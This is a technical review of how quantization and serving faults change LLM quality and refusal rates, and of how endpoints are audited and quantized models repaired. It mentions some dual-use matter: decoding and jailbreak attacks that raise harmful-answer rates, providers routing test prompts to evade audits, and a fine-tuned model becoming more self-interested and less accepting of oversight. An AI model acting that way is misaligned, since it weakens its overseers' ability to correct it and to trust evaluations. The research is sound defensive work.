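This account comes from one person, and its last steps are less certain than the arithmetic of the scale. If that arithmetic is right, an unusually large first request after a restart would leave the scale too coarse for every later request. This opposite case could be harder to notice, because the model would get slightly worse without printing nonsense.

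### How often faults occur, and whether they affect safety

These reports show that certain faults occurred and, in the best cases, exactly how, but they are weak evidence of how common such faults are. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 929 bugs in five server programs, attributed only 17 to numerical mistakes and another 17 to mismatched precision settings. Together these make up under 4% of the bugs, compared with 19.4% in the collection of Gu and colleagues. The two figures don't conflict, because Gu and colleagues searched for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", while most of the bugs in the earlier survey were crashes. One of the earlier survey's 17 numerical mistakes was a mix-up of time units that distorted a speed measurement but did not affect the model's output.

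Both percentages count only problems that someone noticed and reported, so they overrepresent obvious failures in popular open-source programs and do not measure how often running servers have faults. Companies that serve their own models can keep such problems private, and Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail.

None of these sources reports a refusal rate measured while a fault was active. Anthropic includes safety evaluations in its routine checks, but its postmortem gives no safety results for the affected servers. Kübler and colleagues tested retrieval and reasoning. An operator's instructions usually come at the start of a conversation, so a fault that makes a model miss a fact in a long text might also make it follow those instructions less reliably, but nobody has shown this. A researcher with a Hopper chip could test this for the vLLM fault by switching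 off two-level accumulation and measuring refusal rates on long inputs.

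## Tests of paid endpoints and downloadable builds

Outsiders cannot inspect a hosting company's software for faults, and they usually cannot see which weights it runs. They can only send requests to its endpoint and study the replies. If these differ from the published model's replies, there are at least three possible explanations: the provider quantized the model openly, quantized it without saying so, or set it up incorrectly. In their paper on *Ventor-QTest*, a testing method from the Chinese company Tencent, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out that text alone cannot prove which part of a service changed or whether anyone intended the change.

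### Comparing replies with the published weights

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled replies from 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models, and compared them with replies from the weights Meta had published. They score the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same character. They then compute

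distance = (average similarity among the endpoint's replies) + (average similarity among the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Suppose each reply is a single letter. The reference answers A 90% of the time and B otherwise, while the endpoint answers A 70% of the time and B otherwise. Two reference replies then match 82% of the time, two endpoint replies match 58%, and a reference reply matches an endpoint reply 66%, so the distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. Two identical models would have a distance of zero, apart from chance. An endpoint counts as different only if its distance from each of two copies of the model, one 32-bit and one 16-bit, is larger than chance would explain.

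All the models received Wikipedia passages to continue, and the smaller models also received programming tasks and general instructions. The table counts the endpoints that differed on at least one kind of prompt.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
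| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

In all, 11 of the 31 differed. These results describe 2024 and say little about the same companies now. They also don't show how many of the 11 were quantized. Perplexity's replies seemed less varied than the reference replies, which could come from a lower sampling temperature as easily as from altered weights. Only two providers disclosed changes that could affect the output: Fireworks reused stored replies for similar requests, and Together quantized. All four Together endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, but the paper states that no provider learned of the results before publication.)

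Passing the test is weak evidence that a model runs at full precision. In simulations, the test detected a 4-bit NF4 copy of Llama-3.1-8B every time, but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

### Newer surveys

Later surveys cover newer services, but most are small. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) checked four combinations of model and provider in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Llama-3.2-3B differed from the reference at both Nebius and Novita, while Gemma-2-9B at Nebius did not. Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service failed the character-based test every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. The model passed once Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

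*DiFR* (2025) compared four providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were about as close to the reference as expected from the near-BF16 setup it advertises. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from it, which could mean heavy quantization or just a different tokenizer or chat format.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 78 endpoints from 33 providers. Nineteen served the open model gpt-oss-120B. Six of these were sold under labels such as "FP8" or "Turbo", and they scored 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025 than the 13 classed as BF16. The paper presents this as detecting undisclosed quantization, but an "FP8" label discloses it, although "Turbo" only hints at it. The figures also need caution because the paper gives the largest AIME gap between endpoints as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another, and both are far larger than the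 drop FP8 caused in the controlled benchmarks.

An endpoint can also be close to the reference on average but occasionally far from it, for instance if one machine in a pool runs a different build. Wu and colleagues therefore measured both the average deviation and the worst runs on seven endpoints serving DeepSeek models. Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, endpoints with larger deviations in their worst runs tended to have pass rates that fell as the tasks relied on more of the model's output. This result is only suggestive because the study covered just seven endpoints.

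### What providers disclose about precision

Providers usually disclose quantization only as a single label. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, has eight labels from "int4" to "fp32" and a ninth for "unknown", according to its *Quantization* page. The labels don't include the quantization method or the precision of the KV cache. Users can restrict their requests to chosen precisions. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests across all available providers in order of price, according to its *provider routing* documentation, so someone who sets no filter may well get a quantized build.

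### What GLM 5.2 costs at 4 bits

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a 2026 newsletter post, compares three endpoints for GLM 5.2 on 30 hard maths problems. One is run by Z.AI, the model's maker, which serves it in FP8. The other two are labelled FP4. The testers reached all three through OpenRouter, ran each problem three times per endpoint, and divided each endpoint's total bill by its number of correct answers.

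| Endpoint | Listed price of output tokens | Solved, out of 90 | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, FP8 | reference | 88 | reference |
| DeepInfra, FP4 | 32% lower | 82 | 11% higher |
| Parasail, FP4 | same | 85 | 40% higher |

The extra cost came mainly from runaway replies, which reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without giving an answer. Parasail's two runaways made up 27% of the spending there, and without them its average request would have cost 1% more than Z.AI's. DeepInfra's ordinary replies were about 6% longer than Z.AI's, consistent with the longer reasoning seen in laboratory tests. Even with longer replies and six fewer solved problems, DeepInfra should have cost about 23% less per solved problem because of its discount, so runaways probably explain its extra cost too.

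These results rest on five replies. The testers preregistered the runaway rate as their main outcome, and the difference was not statistically significant for either endpoint. The choice of problems also favoured Z.AI, because the testers kept only those its endpoint had already solved once. During that screening, Z.AI's endpoint produced runaway replies on 4 of 45 candidate problems, so FP8 does not prevent runaways, and the true gap in cost may be smaller than the table suggests.

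The evidence that the FP4 endpoints behaved differently is stronger, since both failed the equality test against Z.AI's endpoint. Two FP4 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model trained to account for 4-bit rounding, passed the test against DeepSeek's own endpoint. One of them saved 33%, close to its listed discount of 36%, while the other cost 15% more because of a single runaway response. These results fit the idea that quantization-aware training helps, but they compare only one model of each kind.

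The runaway replies contained fewer hesitation words than normal replies (0.40 per thousand tokens against 1.24 at Parasail). They therefore did not resemble the overthinking that Lotfi and colleagues described, and penalizing hesitation words would probably not have stopped them.

The endpoints were labelled FP4, so the quantization was disclosed, but buyers had little warning of its effects. Nvidia's page for its own FP4 version of GLM 5.2 lists no benchmark loss above 0.81 points. The third-party endpoints whose counts the testers checked under-reported reasoning tokens by 30% to 45%, although the bills were correct.

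### Faulty setup and the Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built a public test for setup errors in served copies of its Kimi models after users reported odd benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings, and the company then found widespread differences between its own endpoint and those of other providers. An earlier version, which Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes, concentrated on tool calls. The current one has six checks:

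- whether the endpoint enforces the required sampling settings
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of image input
- MMMU Pro, a broader test of image input
- AIME 2025, whose long answers can expose cache bugs and damage from quantization
- tool calls, scored on whether the model makes them at the right time and in the right format
- SWE-Bench, a set of full programming tasks, which Moonshot has not released as part of the public code

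A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot competes with the providers it tests, but anyone can rerun the public checks.

A provider can fail a check without having quantized anything. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the earlier version's 4,000 requests on the published Kimi K2 weights, using vLLM. Moonshot's endpoint made 1,286 valid tool calls, and the vLLM server made 218. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray characters in the prompt and rejected tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form.

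After repairs to the chat format, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining failures seem to have been calls to tools not offered in the request, which Moonshot's own service blocks. None of these causes involved precision, but an outsider who saw only the first result could easily have blamed a quantized build.

### Why quantized copies are hard to identify

Rounding to 8 bits changes few of the tokens a model chooses, so 8-bit copies are hard to detect from their replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of telling 8-bit copies from the originals by their text. Classifiers trained on thousands of replies were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best. Benchmarks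 did little better. The FP8 copy of Llama-3-70B scored 0.3 points lower than the original on MMLU and 3.7 points higher on GPQA.

A provider can make detection harder by using the cheaper copy for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that the equality test did no better than chance when one reply in five came from an 8-bit copy. A provider could also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the original model.

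Zhu and colleagues designed their test with such providers in mind. It sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and takes its prompts from real conversations, so its requests look like ordinary traffic. A local copy of the model then answers each prompt 100 times, and the test ranks the endpoint's reply among those 100 by how unexpected its tokens are to the local model. If the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a quantized copy from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test caught 4-bit copies of three models 39% to 64% of the time, and 8-bit copies only 5% to 13% of the time.

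Log-probabilities give a much stronger signal, because rounding shifts them even when the chosen token stays the same. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter return between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. The values also vary with hardware and software, and a dishonest provider can withhold them.

Trusted hardware lets users check which model a provider is running without statistical tests. A protected area of the chip produces a signed record of the software and weights it has loaded, which a user can compare with the published model. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this reduced tokens generated per second by 3% on a busy server and 15% with a single request. The method requires particular chips and the provider's participation.

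*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes cryptographic proofs for a random sample of requests. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check catches 1% of the altered replies. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of detecting the cheating, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. The method slows the server by about 1%, but again works only if the provider cooperates.

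Neither approach shows how a build responds to harmful requests, and none of the endpoint tests in this section measured refusal. Zhu and colleagues came closest by simulating a provider that secretly adds a jailbreak instruction to every request. Their test reliably detected the change, but it used ordinary conversations and didn't count refusals. Even an endpoint's combined results on all of these tests therefore wouldn't show whether it refuses as often as the published model.

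### Public builds that do not work

A downloaded file is easier to investigate than a paid endpoint, because anyone can compare it with a copy rebuilt from the original weights. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 builds from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. These were all the builds of up to 8 GB in 15 families of chat models that can write code. Each build first got 15 easy programming tasks, which takes about 30 seconds. Builds that solved at most two went on to a full set of 164 tasks if high-precision builds of the same model did well.

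Seven builds (2.3%) were essentially useless. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They still produced text at normal speed, and some of it looked plausible. One build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, when asked for a function that returns the length of a string, wrote an introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code.

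When Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files without calibration, every weight matched the library's copy, so the files were what their recipe produces. An earlier version of the study had called most of the seven defective conversions because other people's builds at the same bit width worked, but those builds had used calibration.

Most of the failing builds failed because of their quantization recipe. llama.cpp can use an importance matrix, a record of activations on sample text, to decide which rounding errors matter most. Using one for the 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B raised its score from 0 to between 106 and 113 of the 164 tasks. The library's 4-bit build scored 132. One of the 3-bit builds still scored at most 30. The smaller 1.5B model worked without an importance matrix, so failure can't be predicted from the recipe or the model's size alone.

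Two further failures occurred among 22 files that volunteers had uploaded to Hugging Face. Both were setup faults, because the files lacked a chat template and Ollama used a generic format that the model was not trained on. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 to 98 and 101.

The names of the seven library builds gave their bit width, but the library's pages did not state the recipe or whether anyone had tested the result. Patodiya measured perplexity on five builds and found it was at least 27 times that of the 16-bit model, so a perplexity test would have exposed them. The short screen also detects total failures well, since none of 66 builds that had passed it proved useless on further tasks. It is much less sensitive to partial damage. The 2-bit build of the 1.5B model solved 13 of the 15 screening tasks but only 10 of 49 others, while a 4-bit build solved 28 of those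 49.

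## Why users and routine checks miss the change

A build that refuses 92% of harmful requests instead of 95% seems normal to nearly everyone who uses it, and most tests are too small to detect the difference. By contrast, anyone who tries one of the useless builds that Patodiya found will notice the problem within minutes.

### What a single user can see

A user gets one reply to each prompt, has no full-precision reply to compare it with, and often can't get one. People choose a 4-bit build because the original doesn't fit on their computer, and the makers of closed models don't release the weights.

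Even if a user could compare two replies side by side, a difference between them would be weak evidence of a change, because a service that samples can produce both from the same weights. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation between replies is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. A tester can reduce it by asking each question many times and averaging the results, but a user rarely does.

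Most users also never send a request that the original and quantized models would treat differently when deciding whether to refuse. Someone who sends 20 harmful requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer if the model refuses 95% of the time, and an 81% chance if it refuses 92%, so one such answer is weak evidence of which version is running. A person who wanted the answer has no reason to report it. Providers are more likely to hear about over-refusal, because it frustrates the user.

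### How many prompts a test needs

A test has to be large enough to separate a real change from chance. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. Let p₁ and p₂ be the refusal rates of the original and the build, and δ the difference between them. If each version gets its own random sample of N prompts, the test needs

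N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 95% to 92%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060 prompts per version.

A paired test gives both versions the same prompts. Prompts on which the two agree cancel out, so the uncertainty depends on D, the share of prompts whose label changes:

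N = [1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − δ²)]² / δ².

Medical researchers use this formula to plan comparisons of two screening tools, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If 5% of labels change, with 4% going from refusal to compliance and 1% the other way, the test needs about 430 prompts. The result then depends entirely on the about 22 labels that change.

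The table gives the number of prompts per version for three sizes of loss.

| Fall in refusal rate | Independent samples | Paired, 5% of labels change | Paired, 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 155 | 310 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 | 430 | 870 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,160 | 3,920 | 7,850 |

Pairing helps less when more labels change. Kaya's 4-bit builds changed 8.0% to 18.5% of labels, so 430 prompts may be too few, though Kaya's prompts were harder. The paired test also requires the original model, or at least its reply to every prompt, so a published refusal rate is not enough.

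Many safety tests are smaller than this. With independent samples of 520 prompts per version, the number in AdvBench, a test would detect the three-point fall only about half the time, and with 100 prompts about one time in seven. Detecting changes in rare failures requires far larger tests. If harmful answers doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a test with independent samples would need about 23,500 prompts per version to detect the change.

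A small test that finds "no significant difference" is weak evidence that nothing changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It sets the smallest loss that matters, 0.3 points on its rating scale, and calls two versions equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit.

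### Detecting losses below one point

Benchmark comparisons usually include many questions but often report only one average per version. A reader who treats the two averages as independent overestimates the uncertainty in the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the versions question by question instead. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for optimized models. Let b be the number of questions that only the original gets right and c the number that only the optimized version gets right. If the model has not become worse, each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

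Their clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B with an FP8 KV cache, which scored 0.79 points lower than the original over 25,282 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.44 points, so the loss could plausibly be chance. Comparing the models question by question gives a standard error of 0.19 points. The reported rates imply that about 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance this large would occur about twice in 100,000 trials.

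The smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues attribute to real degradation is 0.29 points, for Llama-3.3-70B with the same kind of cache. This result is much less certain. When they pooled all the questions, its p-value, the probability of a loss at least this large if nothing had changed, was 0.025. They flagged a version if this test or either of two others gave a p-value below 0.05, and they checked more than a dozen versions. Both practices raise the risk of a false alarm. The method can detect losses of this size, but the test should be repeated to confirm this one.

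Fixed thresholds do worse. Ignoring accuracy losses below 2 points would have missed both of these cases. Rejecting any version with at least 5% flips would have caught the 8B cache, which flipped 9.0% of answers, but it would also have rejected an FP8 build of the same model that flipped 8.7% with no loss of accuracy. Rerunning the 16-bit model, or changing its hardware or serving software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8%. The FP8 and 16-bit results are a fair objection to using total flips as a measure of damage.

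*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that in small tests the coin-toss calculation, which is the exact version, has considerably less power to detect a real change than the approximate version behind the 430 figure. Kübler and colleagues partly offset this by testing only for losses, not for changes in either direction.

Questions on which the original and quantized models always agree take compute to run but don't reveal differences between them. In ten sampled runs, the original 8B model got 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark either right every time or wrong every time. Leaving these out still captured 86% of the changes between right and wrong answers caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the FP8 cache. Blatantly harmful requests add little to a safety test for the same reason.

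A significant result doesn't show what caused the change. The 70B model's score fell from 57% to 18% in its 4-bit build, but Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM rather than the 4-bit weights, because the same build lost much less when run in another program.

### What averages leave out

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it can stay flat while refusal changes. Suppose a reference text has 100,000 tokens, and 20 of them each begin a refusal. If rounding cuts the probability of each of those 20 tokens by 63%, the average loss rises by 0.0002 nats and perplexity rises by 0.02%. Most reference texts are encyclopedia articles or web pages with no refusals, so perplexity would not show even this small change. In Kaya's half-error copy of Llama, a 0.5% rise in perplexity accompanied a 5.8-point shift in compliance.

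Average accuracy can also hide the change. If refusal is one of ten equally weighted tests and its score falls by 10 points, the average falls by one point, and small gains on the other tests can cancel that.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports this kind of hidden change after fine-tuning. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the overall score did not move, although the model had become more self-interested and less accepting of human oversight. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two dispositions, and the shift towards self-interest appeared again.

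Test settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it answered like one trained on correct advice, even when up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift that grew steadily with the share of harmful advice. This experiment did not involve quantization, so it only suggests that reasoning might also hide a shift caused by rounding. A test run with reasoning on is not a reliable guide to how a model behaves when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

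### Automatic scores and human ratings

Automatic tests may also miss losses that people notice. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, tested a 103-billion-parameter model from Cohere. With 4-bit weights, its Japanese scores on automatic tests fell by an average of 1.7%, while human raters reported a drop of 16.0%.

The first percentage is a relative fall in test scores. The second comes from native Japanese speakers who compared the two versions' replies to 150 difficult prompts. It means that the 4-bit build won 42% of the comparisons, instead of the 50% expected from equal models. If every comparison had a winner, equal models would produce a gap that large by chance about one time in twenty. On an easier set of prompts, the Japanese raters slightly preferred the 4-bit build. Across French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, it won about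 45% of comparisons on the difficult prompts and 48% on the easier ones. The human ratings therefore suggest that the automatic scores understate the loss, but not by a factor of ten.

The type of task probably explains part of the gap. When GPT-4 was used to judge the same Japanese replies to the difficult prompts, the drop was 15.3%, close to the human figure, although there was no drop with a second automatic judge. Most of the 1.7% average drop came from maths, where the model's Japanese score fell from 63.0 to 58.0. Without maths, the average drop was 0.4%.

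Newer studies confirm that an English test can miss damage in other languages. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) tested small models on a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores 10%. English scores changed little, but a quantized Qwen3.5-4B scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba because it often gave invalid answers. The same model lost only 2.7% in Arabic, so script alone does not predict the damage. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found that 3-bit weights raised perplexity most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Mekala and colleagues had found no consistent difference between scripts on long inputs, which is another reason to test each language separately. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), which covers 55 languages, warns that averaging scores across languages hides the differences between them.

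These studies measure ability, so they don't show whether quantization also weakens refusal more in other languages than in English. An English-only safety test could not detect such a difference.

### Complaints about models that did not change

Users also make the opposite mistake of seeing a decline where there is none. New York Magazine's *Is ChatGPT Getting Dumber?* (2023) reports that about a month after ChatGPT's release, early users accused OpenAI of weakening it. Some commentators attributed such complaints to the novelty wearing off.

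Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested that explanation on 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Voters became harder to satisfy. For the same pair, the share of votes saying that both replies were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Their preferences between models did not change in 2024, when voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

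The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The rise in harsh votes also appeared on easy English prompts, so harder questions don't explain it. Of the 18 most-tested models, 17 had the same upward trend, and subtracting the trend in votes on other models cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Many providers separately deciding to quantize their models would be unlikely to produce such a uniform pattern, although the data would not directly show whether a provider had quantized a "fixed" model during the study. The votes come from people who chose to compare chatbots, and they end in August 2024, so the current rate may be different.

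Some complaints follow real changes. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT's underlying model handled some tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code were also right to complain in the spring of 2026, although none of the three causes the company found was quantization. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that the changes reached different users at different times, so together they felt like a vague decline that was hard to tell from normal variation. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed real faults the year before.

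Evidence that users gather can also mislead. During the Claude Code dispute, some cited falling benchmark results as confirmation of a decline. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the results came from different sets of tasks, and that scores on the shared tasks had changed little. The decline was real, but this comparison was poor evidence for it.

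## Preserving safety during quantization and testing the deployed build

Developers can try to preserve a model's refusals while quantizing its weights, or retrain the quantized build to restore lost refusals. Several methods report large gains, but their main results rarely include tests on harmless requests, so a build that refuses both harmful and harmless requests more often could also score well.

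### Q-resafe

*Q-resafe*, a paper named after its repair method, first measured the damage that four quantization methods did to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Under a decoding attack, which varies sampling settings such as temperature to get harmful answers, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama's attack success rate from 25.1% at 16 bits to 42.4%, an increase of about 17 points. The paper's most striking increase, from 0.3% to 42.4%, compares the 16-bit model on an ordinary test with the AWQ model under this attack.

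Across six attack settings, the rate averaged 24.6% at 16 bits, 34.6% with 8-bit AWQ and 36.4% with 4-bit AWQ. The 8-bit result is surprising because 8-bit weights barely changed refusal in most other audits. A difference in setup between the original and quantized builds might explain part of the increase.

The repair trains the build with DPO on pairs of replies, with the original model's as the better one and the quantized model's as the worse one, so nobody has to label them. To limit side effects, the method updates only the weights with the highest scores:

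score = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|,

where w is a weight and L is the model's loss on a set of sample replies. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The method recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps and rounds its updates to the build's own format. If the sample replies come from ordinary conversations, nothing in this score is specific to safety.

The table shows the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B after one pass through a set of ordinary conversations.

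| Weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Nearly full recovery required updating 60% of the weights, so this result doesn't suggest that refusal depends on a small set of them. In a separate comparison, standard DPO took 9.6 GPU hours to reach 1.5%, and Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU hours to reach 1.6%. The recovery therefore seems to come mostly from the preference training, while selecting which weights to update saves time. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval showed little loss of usefulness, but they don't measure over-refusal.

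### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

For AWQ, which involves no training, Q-resafe kept the high-scoring weights at 16 bits instead of retraining them. This lowered Llama's average rate under the decoding attack from 36.4% to 25.0%, about the same as the original model's.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* uses a score that tries to separate safety from general ability:

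SafeScore = I(safety) − β × I(general).

Each I is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a given weight, measured on AdvBench for safety and on ordinary instructions for general ability. The default β is 1. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the highest-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits, and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits saves little memory. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, more than an 8-bit build needs, and the FP8 builds in the same study already stayed close to the originals on most safety tests. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. With this setting, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the requests in one test set, compared with 6.1% for the original, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell by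 2.7 points.

Some of the gains look too large, because keeping weights at their original values should at best preserve the original behaviour. Llama's share of safe replies to harmful Korean requests was 15.2% at full precision, 9.6% with plain AWQ and 66.1% with 60% of the weights protected. In Arabic, the figures were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. The remaining rounding errors may have pushed the model towards refusing. Over-refusal could explain the gains, but the main results include no test for it. The paper also gives the same Arabic score, 89.101%, for the protected versions of Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

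The test requests differed from those used to score the weights, and some were in other languages. They did not include advanced jailbreaks or ones that adapt to the model's replies.

### Adding safety to the rounding objective

Most quantization methods choose rounded values that reproduce the original model's outputs. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second goal, which is to keep the build's predictions away from those of the base model, the version without safety training. They minimize

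L = KL(chat model, build) − 0.75 × KL(base model, build),

where KL is the KL divergence. The first term covers the chat model's 500 most probable tokens. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models.

With weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best rival method and 62.6% at full precision. Quantizing a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card took 26 minutes instead of 22. However, changing the factor from 0.75 to 0.5 reduced the score to 58.1%, and changing it to 1 reduced it to 59.0%, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best setting. SafetyBench is also a multiple-choice test, and Kharinaev and colleagues found that such a test can miss even the deliberate removal of refusal.

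*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used quantization to repair chat models that had lost refusals through fine-tuning on partly harmful data. While rounding a model to 8 bits, the method preserves the activations for harmless prompts and pushes the activations for harmful prompts away from them. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. The repair took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. These results concern damage from fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the method would repair damage from rounding.

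*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes projection for quantized models fine-tuned with an adapter, a small set of added weights. Projection keeps the part of the adapter's change that lies along directions associated with safe behaviour and discards the rest. The abstract gives no figures for how much safety this restores. In tests by Tan and colleagues on unquantized models, an earlier projection method, Safe LoRA, reduced harmful answers only from 37.3% to 30.5%.

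### Safety training that withstands rounding

A developer can also make refusals more robust before anyone quantizes the model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short refinement stage. Each refinement step shifts the weights θ slightly in a random direction v and then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

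estimated gradient = v × [L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / 2β,

where β sets the size of the shift. These updates favour weights that remain safe after small changes. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
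| After refinement | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The refinement, applied only to the layers most sensitive to error, added 13% to the training time and helped mainly when the activations were also at 4 bits. Refining every layer gave 6.7% with 4-bit weights and 14.0% with 4-bit weights and activations, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

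The HarmBench requests were not in the training data, but the main tests did not use jailbreaks or measure over-refusal, which extra safety training could easily increase.

The study also supports Kaya's finding that general damage to a model poorly predicts how often it refuses. Random noise that raised the original model's perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8 led to harmful answers on 16.7% of requests. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only to 9.0 but led to harmful answers on 21.0%.

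### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training computes each output with rounded numbers but updates a more precise copy of the weights, which it rounds again for the next step.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this in *ReQAT* to reasoning models with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits. They found that many reasoning failures begin at tokens the model is normally confident about, such as digits and operators. Rounding rarely changes the most likely token there, but it raises the chance of sampling a wrong one. Lotfi and colleagues had found that predictions change most at uncertain tokens. Both findings can hold because a change at an uncertain token, such as a connecting word, often does no harm, while a wrong digit can ruin the answer.

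ReQAT first fine-tunes the model at 16 bits, then trains it on some of the same reasoning traces with rounding applied to the model. An added term in the loss rewards confidence at tokens where the model is already fairly sure. The method also adjusts the keys to make the cache easier to round. The table gives accuracy on 120 AIME problems for a total training budget of 350 million tokens.

| Version | Distilled Qwen 14B | Distilled Llama 8B |
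|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, no fine-tuning | 56.8% | 36.7% |
| 16 bits, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 48.8% |
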